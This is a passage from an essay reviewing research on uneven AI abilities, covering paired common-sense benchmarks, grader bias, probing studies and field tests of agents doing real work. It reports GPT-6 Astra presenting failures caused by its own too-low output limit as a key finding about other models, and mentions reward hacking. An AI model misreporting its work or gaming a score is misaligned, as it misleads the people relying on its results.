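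Neither experiment included a trip that didn't require the car, so we can't tell whether the format improved the model's reasoning or just made it more likely to recommend driving. Li and colleagues checked for this by trying three general instructions on both versions of the CORE-100 scenarios. One told the model to think step by step, another to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and the third to break the goal into steps or resources. They tested four models, and only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction produced a clear improvement. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal raised its selectivity by 0.04.

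Other combinations made results worse. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions barely changed its accuracy when the constraint applied but raised its over-activation by 0.05. The instruction would have seemed harmless in a test with only Active questions. In a separate trial, the researchers told models to imagine that the most salient resource or place was unavailable. DeepSeek R1 then acted much more often as if constraints applied, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

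On HOB, the instruction to list conditions made Llama 4 Scout worse on prompts where a constraint applied, which it was supposed to improve. The share of these prompts that the model answered correctly ten times out of ten fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The instruction had looked like a success because the share for all prompts rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but the whole gain came from prompts where the constraint was gone.

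GPT-5.4's results are harder to interpret. It improved on both sorts of prompt on HOB, as it would if the instruction really worked, but the improvement did not appear on CORE-100. The two benchmarks differ in their pairs, answer format and scoring, and Li and colleagues can't say which difference is responsible. They also tried only one wording of each instruction, so a better one may exist.

### When the grader knows about the constraint

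Researchers often use a language model to grade written answers. Li and colleagues found that telling the grader what each question tests can ruin a paired test. They had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers from CORE-100. They already knew which answers were correct, because each answer began with the letter of the chosen option.

When GPT-5.4 had only the question, the correct answer and the response, it graded all 480 responses correctly. In a second test, it also had notes that described the constraint from the Active version, for instance that a drive-through requires a vehicle, and named the tempting wrong answer. It still graded all 360 responses correctly when the constraint applied, but it graded only 25 of the 120 responses to Removed questions correctly. It marked as wrong 95 of the 96 correct responses to those questions.

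With such a grader, a model that correctly drops a constraint looks as if it has over-activated. This is partly because the researchers deliberately chose notes that were misleading for the Removed questions. But it is easy to make the same mistake by accident when using one set of notes for both halves of a pair.

HOB used a different grader, which did receive a note when the constraint was gone. Even so, two people who regraded a sample agreed with the grader less often on those prompts (75% and 87% of the time) than on the others (89% to 97%). This is another reason not to rely too heavily on HOB's figure of 73.9%.

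### Broader tests without pairs

Other benchmarks cover more kinds of unstated fact but don't include matched questions. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has 100 brainteasers in 20 categories. In one, someone whose internet connection is down is deciding whether to search online for a solution or call the provider. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, got 80.3% right, and GPT-4o got 39.7%.

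Questions about an object that has to be present tied for the lowest average, at 40%. GPT-4o and its smaller version got none of them right, which lowers the average considerably, while Claude Opus 4.6 got 73%. Tang also included questions where a remark is sarcastic or is really a request. These are among the few questions in these benchmarks that directly test whether a model understands what a speaker means, and the average score on them was 56.7%. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score by 27 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 33.

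Each category has only five questions, so these figures are rough. Tang describes ten runs of each question, but the published totals of 300 answers per model imply three. Each category would then have 15 answers per model, and one answer would change the score by 6.7 percentage points. Tang also didn't test the questions on people, and some may not have the obvious answer that Tang assumes. For example, BrainBench's correct answer for getting a boat to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore is to sail it, but a boat that needs repair may not be fit to sail. All eight models failed three questions every time, which could reflect a shared weakness or a fault in the questions.

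In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 1,145 requests that can't succeed, such as fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request includes numbers that could prompt a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the problem and declined to go along with the request 54.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time. Wu and colleagues revised and selected the questions to make a strong model fail, so these figures don't estimate how often the models fail in everyday use.

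In some answers, a model noticed the problem and went ahead anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 did this in 13.5% of cases, roughly a fifth of the answers in which it noticed the problem. GPT-5.5 did so in 21.7% of cases, roughly a third of the answers in which it noticed.

Wu and colleagues then took such answers from four other models and asked about the relevant fact directly, without the misleading request. Over 90% of the new answers were correct. The researchers conclude that the models have the necessary common sense but fail to use it. This is convincing for these answers, in which the models had already shown that they noticed the problem. But we can infer little from it about the more common cases in which Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 gave no sign of noticing, which made up 31% and 32% of their answers.

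Wu and colleagues gave two models a general instruction to check whether a request was feasible, and both models' scores improved greatly. But every request in the benchmark is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. To know whether the instruction helps, we would also have to test models on ordinary, feasible requests.

### Retests and newer models

Some models still failed the original question months after it became famous. *The Carwash Test, Part II* (Horrocks, May 2026) reported 21 failures in 51 runs in consumer chat apps, using a car wash 100 feet away. With extended reasoning off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word. With it on, only GPT-5.4 failed. Each configuration was run only once, so any of these results could be a fluke. The overall count also depends heavily on which models are included. In one later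 poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 votes were for walking, but in a smaller poll by Opper, 15 of 29 were for driving.

Improvement on this question may not mean much. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, said that it had stopped working as a test because models had learned it from Reddit. Horrocks's results show that this wasn't true of every model, but a right answer is still less informative when the question is well known. Paired questions help somewhat, because a model that has just memorised "drive" will also tell people to drive when they only want a gift card.

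The newest paired results come from July 2026, before today's leading models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, were released. Those models may do better on presence constraints, since two of the ten models tested in CORE-100 already got all of them right. But newer models don't always do better, since GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, a month after Claude Opus 4.6, and missed more than half of the presence constraints, all of which Opus 4.6 got right.

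## Why the gaps arise

How long the gaps in models' abilities will last depends partly on what causes them. A model that has the relevant knowledge but fails to use it may need only a little more training. If the knowledge was never in the training data, developers have to find or create data that contains it. If the ability depends on living a human life, with a body and something at stake, more data may not help at all.

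### Knowledge that a model does not use

Tang thinks that models which fail brainteasers usually have the knowledge they need but don't activate it. They have learned from millions of examples that walking to a nearby place is sensible, and they apply this pattern even when the person has to bring something along. Tang infers this from the models' wrong answers, whereas Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tested the idea by examining the internal activity of two open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B.

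As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. The researchers took 100 scenarios, each with one version in which a hidden constraint applied and another in which it didn't. They recorded the numbers at the end of each prompt, before the model wrote anything. Then they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from those numbers which version the model had just read. On scenarios left out of its training, the probe was right 94.5% of the time at the best layer of Qwen3-14B and 88.0% at the best layer of GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 50% for guessing.

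A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Li, Krishnan and Padman used activation patching. They gave the model a prompt that stated the constraint outright and saved the numbers it computed at the layer where the probe worked best. Then they gave it the ordinary prompt and replaced the numbers at that layer with the saved ones. If the saved numbers carried what the model had been missing, it should now lean more towards the right answer.

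They measured the lean in nats, as the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability minus that of the tempting answer's probability. A score of 0 means the two answers are equally likely, and each additional nat multiplies the odds in favour of the right answer by about 2.7. In Qwen3-14B, the patch raised the average score by 6.4 nats, from 1.40 to 7.78, which takes the odds from about four to one to about 2,400 to one. In GPT-OSS-20B, the score barely changed (−0.07 nats).

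Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that these failures are "a routing problem, not a knowledge problem". In their view, both models represent the constraint, but the information doesn't reliably reach the decision. GPT-OSS-20B is their clearest case, because its probe was accurate but the patch made no difference.

### What the probe may have detected

A classifier will use any difference that separates its two groups. In The Yale Review, Mitchell describes a neural network that was very accurate at spotting malignant skin lesions. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph, because doctors' pictures of malignant lesions often included one.

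The probe could be relying on the wording of the prompts rather than on the constraint itself. Li, Krishnan and Padman took their scenarios from HOB, the older benchmark, in which removing the constraint often meant rewriting much of the prompt. The two versions differ in length by ten words on average. Testing the probe on new scenarios stops it from relying on words that occur in only one scenario, but it could still rely on phrases that recur across the rewrites, such as picking something up instead of having something done.

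The layer-by-layer results make this a serious worry. The probe reached 80% accuracy at the third of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers and 82% at the second of GPT-OSS-20B's 24. Layers that early mostly process words and short phrases, and they seem unlikely to encode the fact that the car must come along. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy kept rising through the later layers, so the probe may have detected something beyond vocabulary there. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy was 87.5% at the fourth layer and never rose above 88.0%.

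The researchers checked that the probe worked about equally well on both kinds of prompt, but a probe that detected wording would also pass that check. A better control would be prompts reworded just as heavily with the constraint left in. If the probe misclassified those, it was detecting the wording. The closely matched pairs in CORE-100 would also help, and Li and colleagues name probing and patching on such pairs as a natural next step.

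The patching result for Qwen3-14B is stronger evidence because it involves changing the decision, not just predicting a label. However, the patch replaces everything the model represents at that point, which may include a preference for the right answer that it had already formed after reading the stated constraint. The researchers would then have copied a conclusion rather than a missing fact. A copied conclusion should also have pushed the model strongly towards caution on the prompts without a constraint, but the score on those prompts moved by only 0.84 nats, so the effect does seem to depend on the situation the prompt describes. We still can't tell how many wrong answers the patch corrected, because the model already favoured the right answer on average without it.

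The failure to shift GPT-OSS-20B is harder to interpret. The researchers replaced the activity at one layer and one position, and acknowledge that a broader intervention might have worked. If the probe was detecting words, there may also have been no constraint signal to copy.

Their experiment with graded hints supports the routing account without relying on a probe. The reasoning is that a partial hint can only help a model that can supply the rest. They gave six models increasingly explicit hints in four steps, and compared each hint with irrelevant sentences of similar length and form. Accuracy rose at every step, while the irrelevant sentences had almost no effect. By the second or third step, accuracy was more than ten percentage points higher with the hints than with the irrelevant sentences.

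### Does thinking make models worse?

Li, Krishnan and Padman also report that when the constraint was absent, none of four models in thinking mode, where they reason at length before answering, scored above 0.22. If that were true, reasoning would make models treat almost every constraint as if it applied. But the forced-choice results from CORE-100, where a program reads which option the model picked, look very different.

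| Model | Free answers, standard run | Free answers, thinking mode | Forced choice (CORE-100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.60 | −0.02 to 0.04 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.76 | 0.17 to 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.78 | 0.19 to 0.22 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.79 | 0.17 to 0.22 | 0.69 |

*Accuracy when the constraint is absent*

DeepSeek R1 is the most useful case because it always reasons before answering and has no setting for how long. The researchers recorded a thinking budget for it, but the number had no effect on the model. Its standard and thinking-mode runs were therefore the same test, so thinking can't have caused its accuracy to fall from 0.76 to 0.20 or less.

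The most likely cause is the grading, which a language model, Qwen3-32B, did for all the free-text answers. In the CORE-100 study, a different grader marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong when its notes described a constraint that no longer applied. Similar notes may have made correct answers in the thinking-mode runs look like mistakes, but this has not been proved. The two studies also used different scenarios and answer formats, and a model may hedge more in free text than when it has to pick a letter. But neither difference can explain why DeepSeek R1's results were inconsistent within one study. The accuracy of −0.02 for Claude Opus 4.6 is impossible, so at least one of the figures is wrong.

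The same doubt applies to another of their findings, that asking models to think step by step greatly increased errors. For the four models that both studies tested this way, the instruction raised errors on constraint-absent prompts by roughly 40 to 60 percentage points in their experiment, but by about one point at most in CORE-100. Regrading the saved answers with a grader given only the question, the right answer and the response could settle the matter. The doubt doesn't extend to the probe and patching results, because they don't depend on the grader.

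### Explaining an idea and applying it

Other researchers have found gaps between knowledge and use without looking inside a model. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) first ask why exams work for people. An exam covers only a tiny fraction of what a student might need to know about a concept, but it works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake.

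Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a "keystone" if, of all the ways people actually interpret a concept, only the correct one leads to correct answers on every question. A person who passes must therefore understand the concept. But a model might interpret the concept in a way that no person does, pass the same questions, and then make mistakes that no person who passed would make. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that supposedly impressed visitors with their façades.

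"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of it, and equally often when asked to edit one. For recognising examples, the paper reports a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means pure guessing, so the models got about 27% of those questions wrong.

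In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a line of a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, recognized that it didn't rhyme. To measure how often models contradict themselves like this, the researchers had them produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a fresh conversation which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, compared with only about 2% for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Reasoning seems to have made these models more consistent, but it didn't make DeepSeek R1 much better at using the concepts. It failed as often as the others did overall at producing examples and more often at editing them.

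The argument assumes that a correct definition is good evidence of understanding in people, but teachers know plenty of students who can recite a definition and can't apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this objection and also required models to classify several examples correctly before crediting them with the concept. Later performance improved only modestly. However, they judged informally, without measuring it, that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. The models they tested are also from 2024 and early 2025.

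The result can also support doubts about two of the claims behind the old argument about capable systems. When GPT-4o recognises its own bad rhyme, it has the concept but failed to apply it. When a model gives a textbook definition and then misclassifies examples, it may have grasped only the wording, which would be a failure of comprehension.

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, come closer to the question of what people intend. They had language models draft 3,600 two-sentence stories in which someone is unaware of something important, and kept the 1,147 that human annotators approved. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in the supermarket and walks to the cashier, but the crisps inside are mouldy. The models being tested had to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question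 has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5, which the researchers added in a later version, almost always gave the right answer when asked whether Mary was aware of the mould, but predicted her behaviour correctly less than two-thirds of the time. This makes its full marks for theory of mind from Hendrycks and colleagues less convincing, because their sample question about mouldy crisps covered only whether the shopper was likely to know about the mould.

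Scores far below 50% on the last question suggest that the models weren't guessing. They may have been answering a different question, such as whether buying mouldy crisps is a good idea. But when Gu and colleagues put a model's own earlier answer, that Mary didn't know, back into the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for predicting behaviour rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, and its score for judging it rose from 24.9% to 84.1%. The model had already worked out everything in the reminder, so this is some of the clearest evidence that a model can understand a person's state of mind and not use that understanding. Even with the reminder, GPT-4o judged only 42.2% of the actions correctly.

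Telling the models to think step by step helped less. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox that has a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned carefully about the danger of snakes and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control. The reasoning didn't help here because none of it was about what the neighbour could see.

If the main problem is that models don't use what they know, the gaps could close quickly. Developers would only have to teach models to consult their existing knowledge of things like cars and supermarkets. The perfect scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on presence constraints suggest that this can happen. Learning when a fact is irrelevant may take longer, as both models still acted on absent constraints, in 18% and 17% of cases respectively.

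### Distance from the training data

Another explanation is that models do well on tasks that resemble their training data and badly on other tasks, whether or not people find them hard. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests this with programming. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems, from adding two numbers to counting how far a list is from being sorted, and asked five models to solve them in ordinary languages and in five esoteric ones invented mostly for fun. The esoteric languages can express any algorithm that Python can. A solution counted only if it passed all six tests.

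| Language | What a program looks like | Public repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary code | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight commands that move along a tape | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Instructions on a two-dimensional grid | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Combinations of a few basic functions | 25 | 1.2% |
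| Shakespeare | Dialogue in a play | 11 | 2.5% |

The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, so they had no trouble with the algorithms. The highest score in an esoteric language was 11.2%, or nine problems out of 80, which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98 with up to five attempts and feedback from running its code. The models had the full documentation for each language, and three worked examples improved their scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

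These languages are also awkward, not just unfamiliar. Their inventors designed them that way, and an experienced Python programmer would struggle with most of them. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that scarce data and strange syntax both contribute. The scores also don't follow the number of repositories very closely. Models did best in Befunge-98, which has far fewer repositories than Brainfuck and fewer than Whitespace, where they solved nothing. A fairer test of familiarity would use a new language that people find easy to learn.

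Bhatia avoids this problem by training a model from scratch, so he knows exactly what was in its data. He generated a million random starting boards for the 15 puzzle, had a conventional algorithm solve each one, and trained a small language model to imitate the solutions. The model solved 99.9% of new random boards. It can't have memorised them, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements. In a test on 3,000 boards, it made the same moves as the algorithm on 2,996, found a different solution for two, and failed on two.

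Bhatia gave the model a sliding-tile puzzle that was one move from being solved. The model made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a puzzle that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

The gap arose because random boards are almost never easy. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards will most likely include none. This model was trained only on hard boards, without the easy ones a child starts with when learning the puzzle.

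Every solution in the training data passes through a board that is one move from solved. The model had therefore made that last move correctly a million times in training, but always after a long series of other moves and never at the start. In a sense it had the ability but didn't use it, because the situation didn't look like the ones in which it had learned to. Perhaps the two explanations are often the same, and a model seems not to use its knowledge because the situation is far from its training data.

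Bhatia's model is tiny and was trained only by imitation on one puzzle, whereas a frontier model is trained on text about almost everything. But something similar could happen with everyday facts. People rarely write down that the car has to come to the car wash, because it is too obvious, while advice to walk short distances is common. Such obvious facts may be scarce in text, much as easy boards are scarce among random ones.

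On this account, developers can close any gap they know about by adding the right data, and easy boards would presumably fix Bhatia's model. But other gaps will remain wherever data is thin, and failures will move towards situations that nobody thought to include. Mitchell gives an example from programming, where GPT-4 did extremely well on questions published before its training ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. A model that generalised as well as people do would not need its gaps filled one by one. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

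### What a computer can check and what nobody writes down

Developers also choose what to train on, and they can train hardest on tasks that a computer can grade. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued that this is one reason to expect AI to stay uneven. Mathematics and code give reinforcement learning a reliable signal of success, but it may take years to find out whether a business strategy worked. Planning a child's summer, which means fitting together camps, dates, reviews and friends' plans, isn't intellectually demanding, but it would also be hard to grade automatically.

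Karpathy explains uneven abilities similarly, stressing how much the pressures of training differ from those that shaped animals. His explanation fits the general pattern well but doesn't directly explain the car wash failures. A computer can easily check whether a model said "walk" or "drive", so developers could have trained on thousands of such questions. Probably nobody had thought it necessary. The explanation applies better to open-ended requests. For example, a program can check that code passes its tests but not that the user wanted that code. Training on what a program can check may even teach a model to pursue the score at the expense of the purpose, which is called reward hacking.

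Toner's second reason is that a model can use only what it learned in training and what is in its context window, the text it can read at one time. A codebase is already text, so it fits well. She contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages their centre's finances at Georgetown. That job involves using several clumsy online systems and guidance documents, some out of date, and knowing whom to ask for an exception and whether to email or call. Much of this exists only in people's heads and relationships.

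We learn little about comprehension from a failure caused by missing context, because a brilliant new employee would make the same mistakes in the first week. Whether the model notices that something is missing and asks about it, as a sensible new employee would, matters more. The car wash question is different because it includes everything a reader needs to answer it.

Toner adds two more sources of unevenness. Some settings are adversarial, so an AI that works well for a friendly research team may be unusable where outsiders try to trick it. And many jobs that look purely mental depend on physical experience. She doubts that an AI without decades of tinkering in a laboratory could advise an experimental chemist over a video call as well as a veteran scientist could.

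None of this comes from a controlled experiment. The question most worth testing is how much training on tasks with checkable answers improves other abilities. If the improvement spreads widely, the gaps should shrink even where no computer can grade the work. Zhou and colleagues found some evidence that it does spread. Reasoning models were better at modelling other minds and at picking out relevant information, though the researchers had few suitable questions. If the improvement spreads only a little, AI will keep improving faster at mathematics and code than at other tasks. Toner leans tentatively towards thinking that the unevenness will last. She accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, but thinks the order in which abilities arrive will matter a great deal along the way. She also admits that AI might remove its own weaknesses once it can do AI research,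 as some people expect.

### Learning from language without living

Mitchell gives the most pessimistic explanation. She argues that people learn differently from language models. We look for information, experiment, and have bodies, desires and a sense of ourselves and others. Most of us also care a great deal about the consequences of our actions. A language model begins by passively predicting text. Mitchell grants that text contains an enormous amount of information about the world, but thinks models' strange and inconsistent errors show that whatever internal picture of the world they have isn't like ours. She quotes a stronger claim by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence.

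Sutskever took the opposite view in 2023, arguing that predicting the next word well requires learning about the world that produced the words, including people's "hopes, dreams, and motivations". His later remark about poor generalisation doesn't necessarily contradict this, since a model could learn a lot about people and still fail to apply that knowledge in new situations.

The results so far only partly support Mitchell. The results of the visual tests in ActiveVision, where people search a picture and models mostly work from a first impression, are what we would expect if active looking matters. The car wash questions are a harder case for her. No model has driven a car, yet Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on the 16 questions of that type in CORE-100. If understanding why the car must come along required a body, they should have failed.

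The contrast between models and people may also be less sharp than it looks. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that they share mechanisms in everyday reasoning, and points out that people's performance on logic problems depends heavily on what the problems are about. Critics often say that models only match patterns, so that a model predicts a dropped glass will break because "glass" and "break" often occur together, whereas people simulate the fall. But more than a quarter of the people Rapidata asked about the car wash chose to walk, despite their physical experience of the world.

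Today's systems don't quite fit Mitchell's description either. Developers train them on images as well as text, and through reinforcement learning they try things and learn from the results, though mostly in software and with goals that someone else chose. This makes part of her view testable. If models lack learning by acting, then those that learn this way should lose their odd failures faster than models of similar skill that learned mainly from text, including on tasks unlike the ones they practised. If they instead need to care about consequences, practice alone won't be enough. Models might then get better at predicting consequences but still overlook them when nobody asks about them.

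## Field studies of models doing real work

Field studies give real work to models, or to people using them. This work involves more facts than a short question about a car wash, and the important fact may be in one of many files, with nobody to point it out. These studies come closer than puzzles to the situation in the old argument, where a capable system has to work out what people want. But their results are harder to interpret. An agent may do a job badly because it misjudged what the job was for, or because nobody gave it the right document.

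### Consultants with GPT-4

Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the term "jagged technological frontier" in a 2023 study at Boston Consulting Group. They randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in prompting.

Some of the consultants worked through 18 tasks about developing a new shoe, from brainstorming to marketing. The researchers expected GPT-4 to be good at these. Consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks on average, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher in quality.

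The others received a business case that the researchers had designed to mislead GPT-4. They had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with staff. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. About 84% of the consultants working without AI got it right, compared with 60% to 70% of those using GPT-4.

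The consultants using GPT-4 could also read the interviews, so the loss of accuracy reflects how much they trusted the model as well as what it could do. Because the researchers chose a single task for its difficulty, we can't infer from the result how much of a consultant's job was beyond GPT-4.

Three years later, Mollick, one of the experiment's co-authors, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He thinks its remaining unevenness is harder to describe because it no longer consists of simple errors or made-up facts.

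### Can models do Epoch AI's work?

Epoch AI looked for the remaining gaps in what models can do by giving them its own work. In October 2026, it tested six models on 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each model got its own workspace, a Google account, and about the same context as a new employee. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch graded the work by the standards it applies to its staff.

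Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of the models' work if an employee had submitted it.

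The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that depended on judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities.

GPT-6 Astra had set the limit itself, so it had the information it needed to explain the blank answers. The task also required no unusual technical skill at that point. The model had to keep track of the fact that the experiment was meant to measure the models' abilities, and check whether the blank answers did that. A careful researcher would probably have raised the limit and rerun the experiment.

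Task length alone doesn't seem to explain such mistakes. Mantell and Stewart also report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs of *Slay the Spire*, a long strategy game, at the basic difficulty. The rules of a game define winning, though, so a player never has to ask whether the score measures the right thing.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. When analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

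On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference makes the other faults harder to fix, because a model that can't recognise a better report is less likely to revise its own.

Missing a key finding is more like misunderstanding a report's purpose than a calculation error is. Readers want to know what changed or what to do next, and a report can bury that answer even if every statement in it is true. But a newcomer to the field might understand that purpose and still miss the finding because they lack the expertise to know which results are surprising.

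These results come from one organisation, and hand grading can be biased if graders know which work came from a model. The task selection also makes the models look worse than they would across all of Epoch's work. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### OpenAI's research tasks

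OpenAI has much more data on agents at work because its researchers use them all day. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) estimates how often agents finish the tasks that researchers give them.

| Research task | Estimated success, March 2026 | Estimated success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

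Success means an agent completed the task without human intervention. The rate ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that the time bands are also based on estimates, in this case of how long each task would take a person.

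Longer tasks failed less often than we might expect if occasional slips were the only cause of failure. If a six-hour task were like two three-hour tasks in a row, each with a 46% chance of success, the agent would complete both about 21% of the time, but the estimate for longer tasks is 35%. Success may depend more on the kind of task than on its length. Researchers may also be more careful about which long tasks they hand over.

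The choice of which tasks to delegate affects all of these figures. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so the improvement could reflect better models or better decisions about what to delegate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents were still rarely used for high-level planning between January and August. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how agents would do at the open-ended work that researchers mostly kept for themselves.

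Success rates also depend on how OpenAI treats unclear results. The Rundown AI notes that the success charts in an earlier report, from September, excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 20 of 100 tasks had uncertain outcomes and agents succeeded at 46% of the other 80, or about 37 tasks, the true success rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. In the same report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band had needed human intervention, so most of those successes don't show that an agent could work alone.

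The difference between 79% and 25% is clear evidence of uneven ability at work, but not of poor understanding of goals. Code that serves models has to be fast as well as correct, so an agent could know exactly what its user wanted and still be unable to write the code. The researchers' complaints in interviews are more relevant to understanding. They criticised the agents' research judgement and the amount of "AI slop", or low-quality output, though one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

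### Projects from 55 fields

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of California, Berkeley, that appeared in June 2026, tested agents on a much wider range of jobs. The researchers worked with more than 250 experts to collect 1,490 tasks from 55 fields in which people work mainly on computers, including law, radiology and animation. Models scored below 25%, according to The College Fix's July report, *‘Far from human level’* (2026).

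The experts submitted completed projects, many of which had taken them days or weeks. Engineers turned each one into a task on a virtual computer with the necessary files and software. The agent could see the instructions but not the expert's finished work, which the researchers used for scoring. Where possible, a program checked the results, for instance by comparing the figures in a spreadsheet or measuring the surface of a 3D model.

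Sun and colleagues divided the public tasks into three groups. The table shows two of the best combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent.

| Group of tasks | Codex with GPT-5.5: fully correct | Codex with GPT-5.5: average score | Claude Code with Fable 5: fully correct | Claude Code with Fable 5: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (67 tasks) | 38.1% | 64.7% | 34.3% | 63.4% |
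| Full-Spectrum (55 tasks) | 22.7% | 36.0% | 20.9% | 34.1% |
| Last-Exam (38 tasks) | 0% | 11.2% | 0% | 5.2% |

Codex with GPT-5.5 completed 24.0% of tasks, the best overall result. The same combination scores 82% on Terminal-Bench, a popular test of command-line work.

The zeros in the last row are less surprising given that the researchers put the hardest tasks in that group. The Full-Spectrum group is more informative because it has at least one task from every field. The scoring is also strict. In many tasks, an agent scores zero if it misses a particular requirement, such as delivering every file. In one task, an agent had to write out the sheet music for a piece. It exported a playable version but scored zero because the researchers could not confirm that it had produced the printed sheet music and a required screenshot.

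A client might be just as strict. In the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, human judges decide whether an agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test was released. Performance is low but improving quickly, and developers have since replaced the models in both sets of results.

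Sun and colleagues also examined why Claude Code failed when running Opus 4.7, a weaker model. They attributed roughly three-quarters of the failures to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, and concluded that the main problem was a lack of specialist knowledge. Agents often wrote improvised scripts instead of using the software a professional would have chosen.

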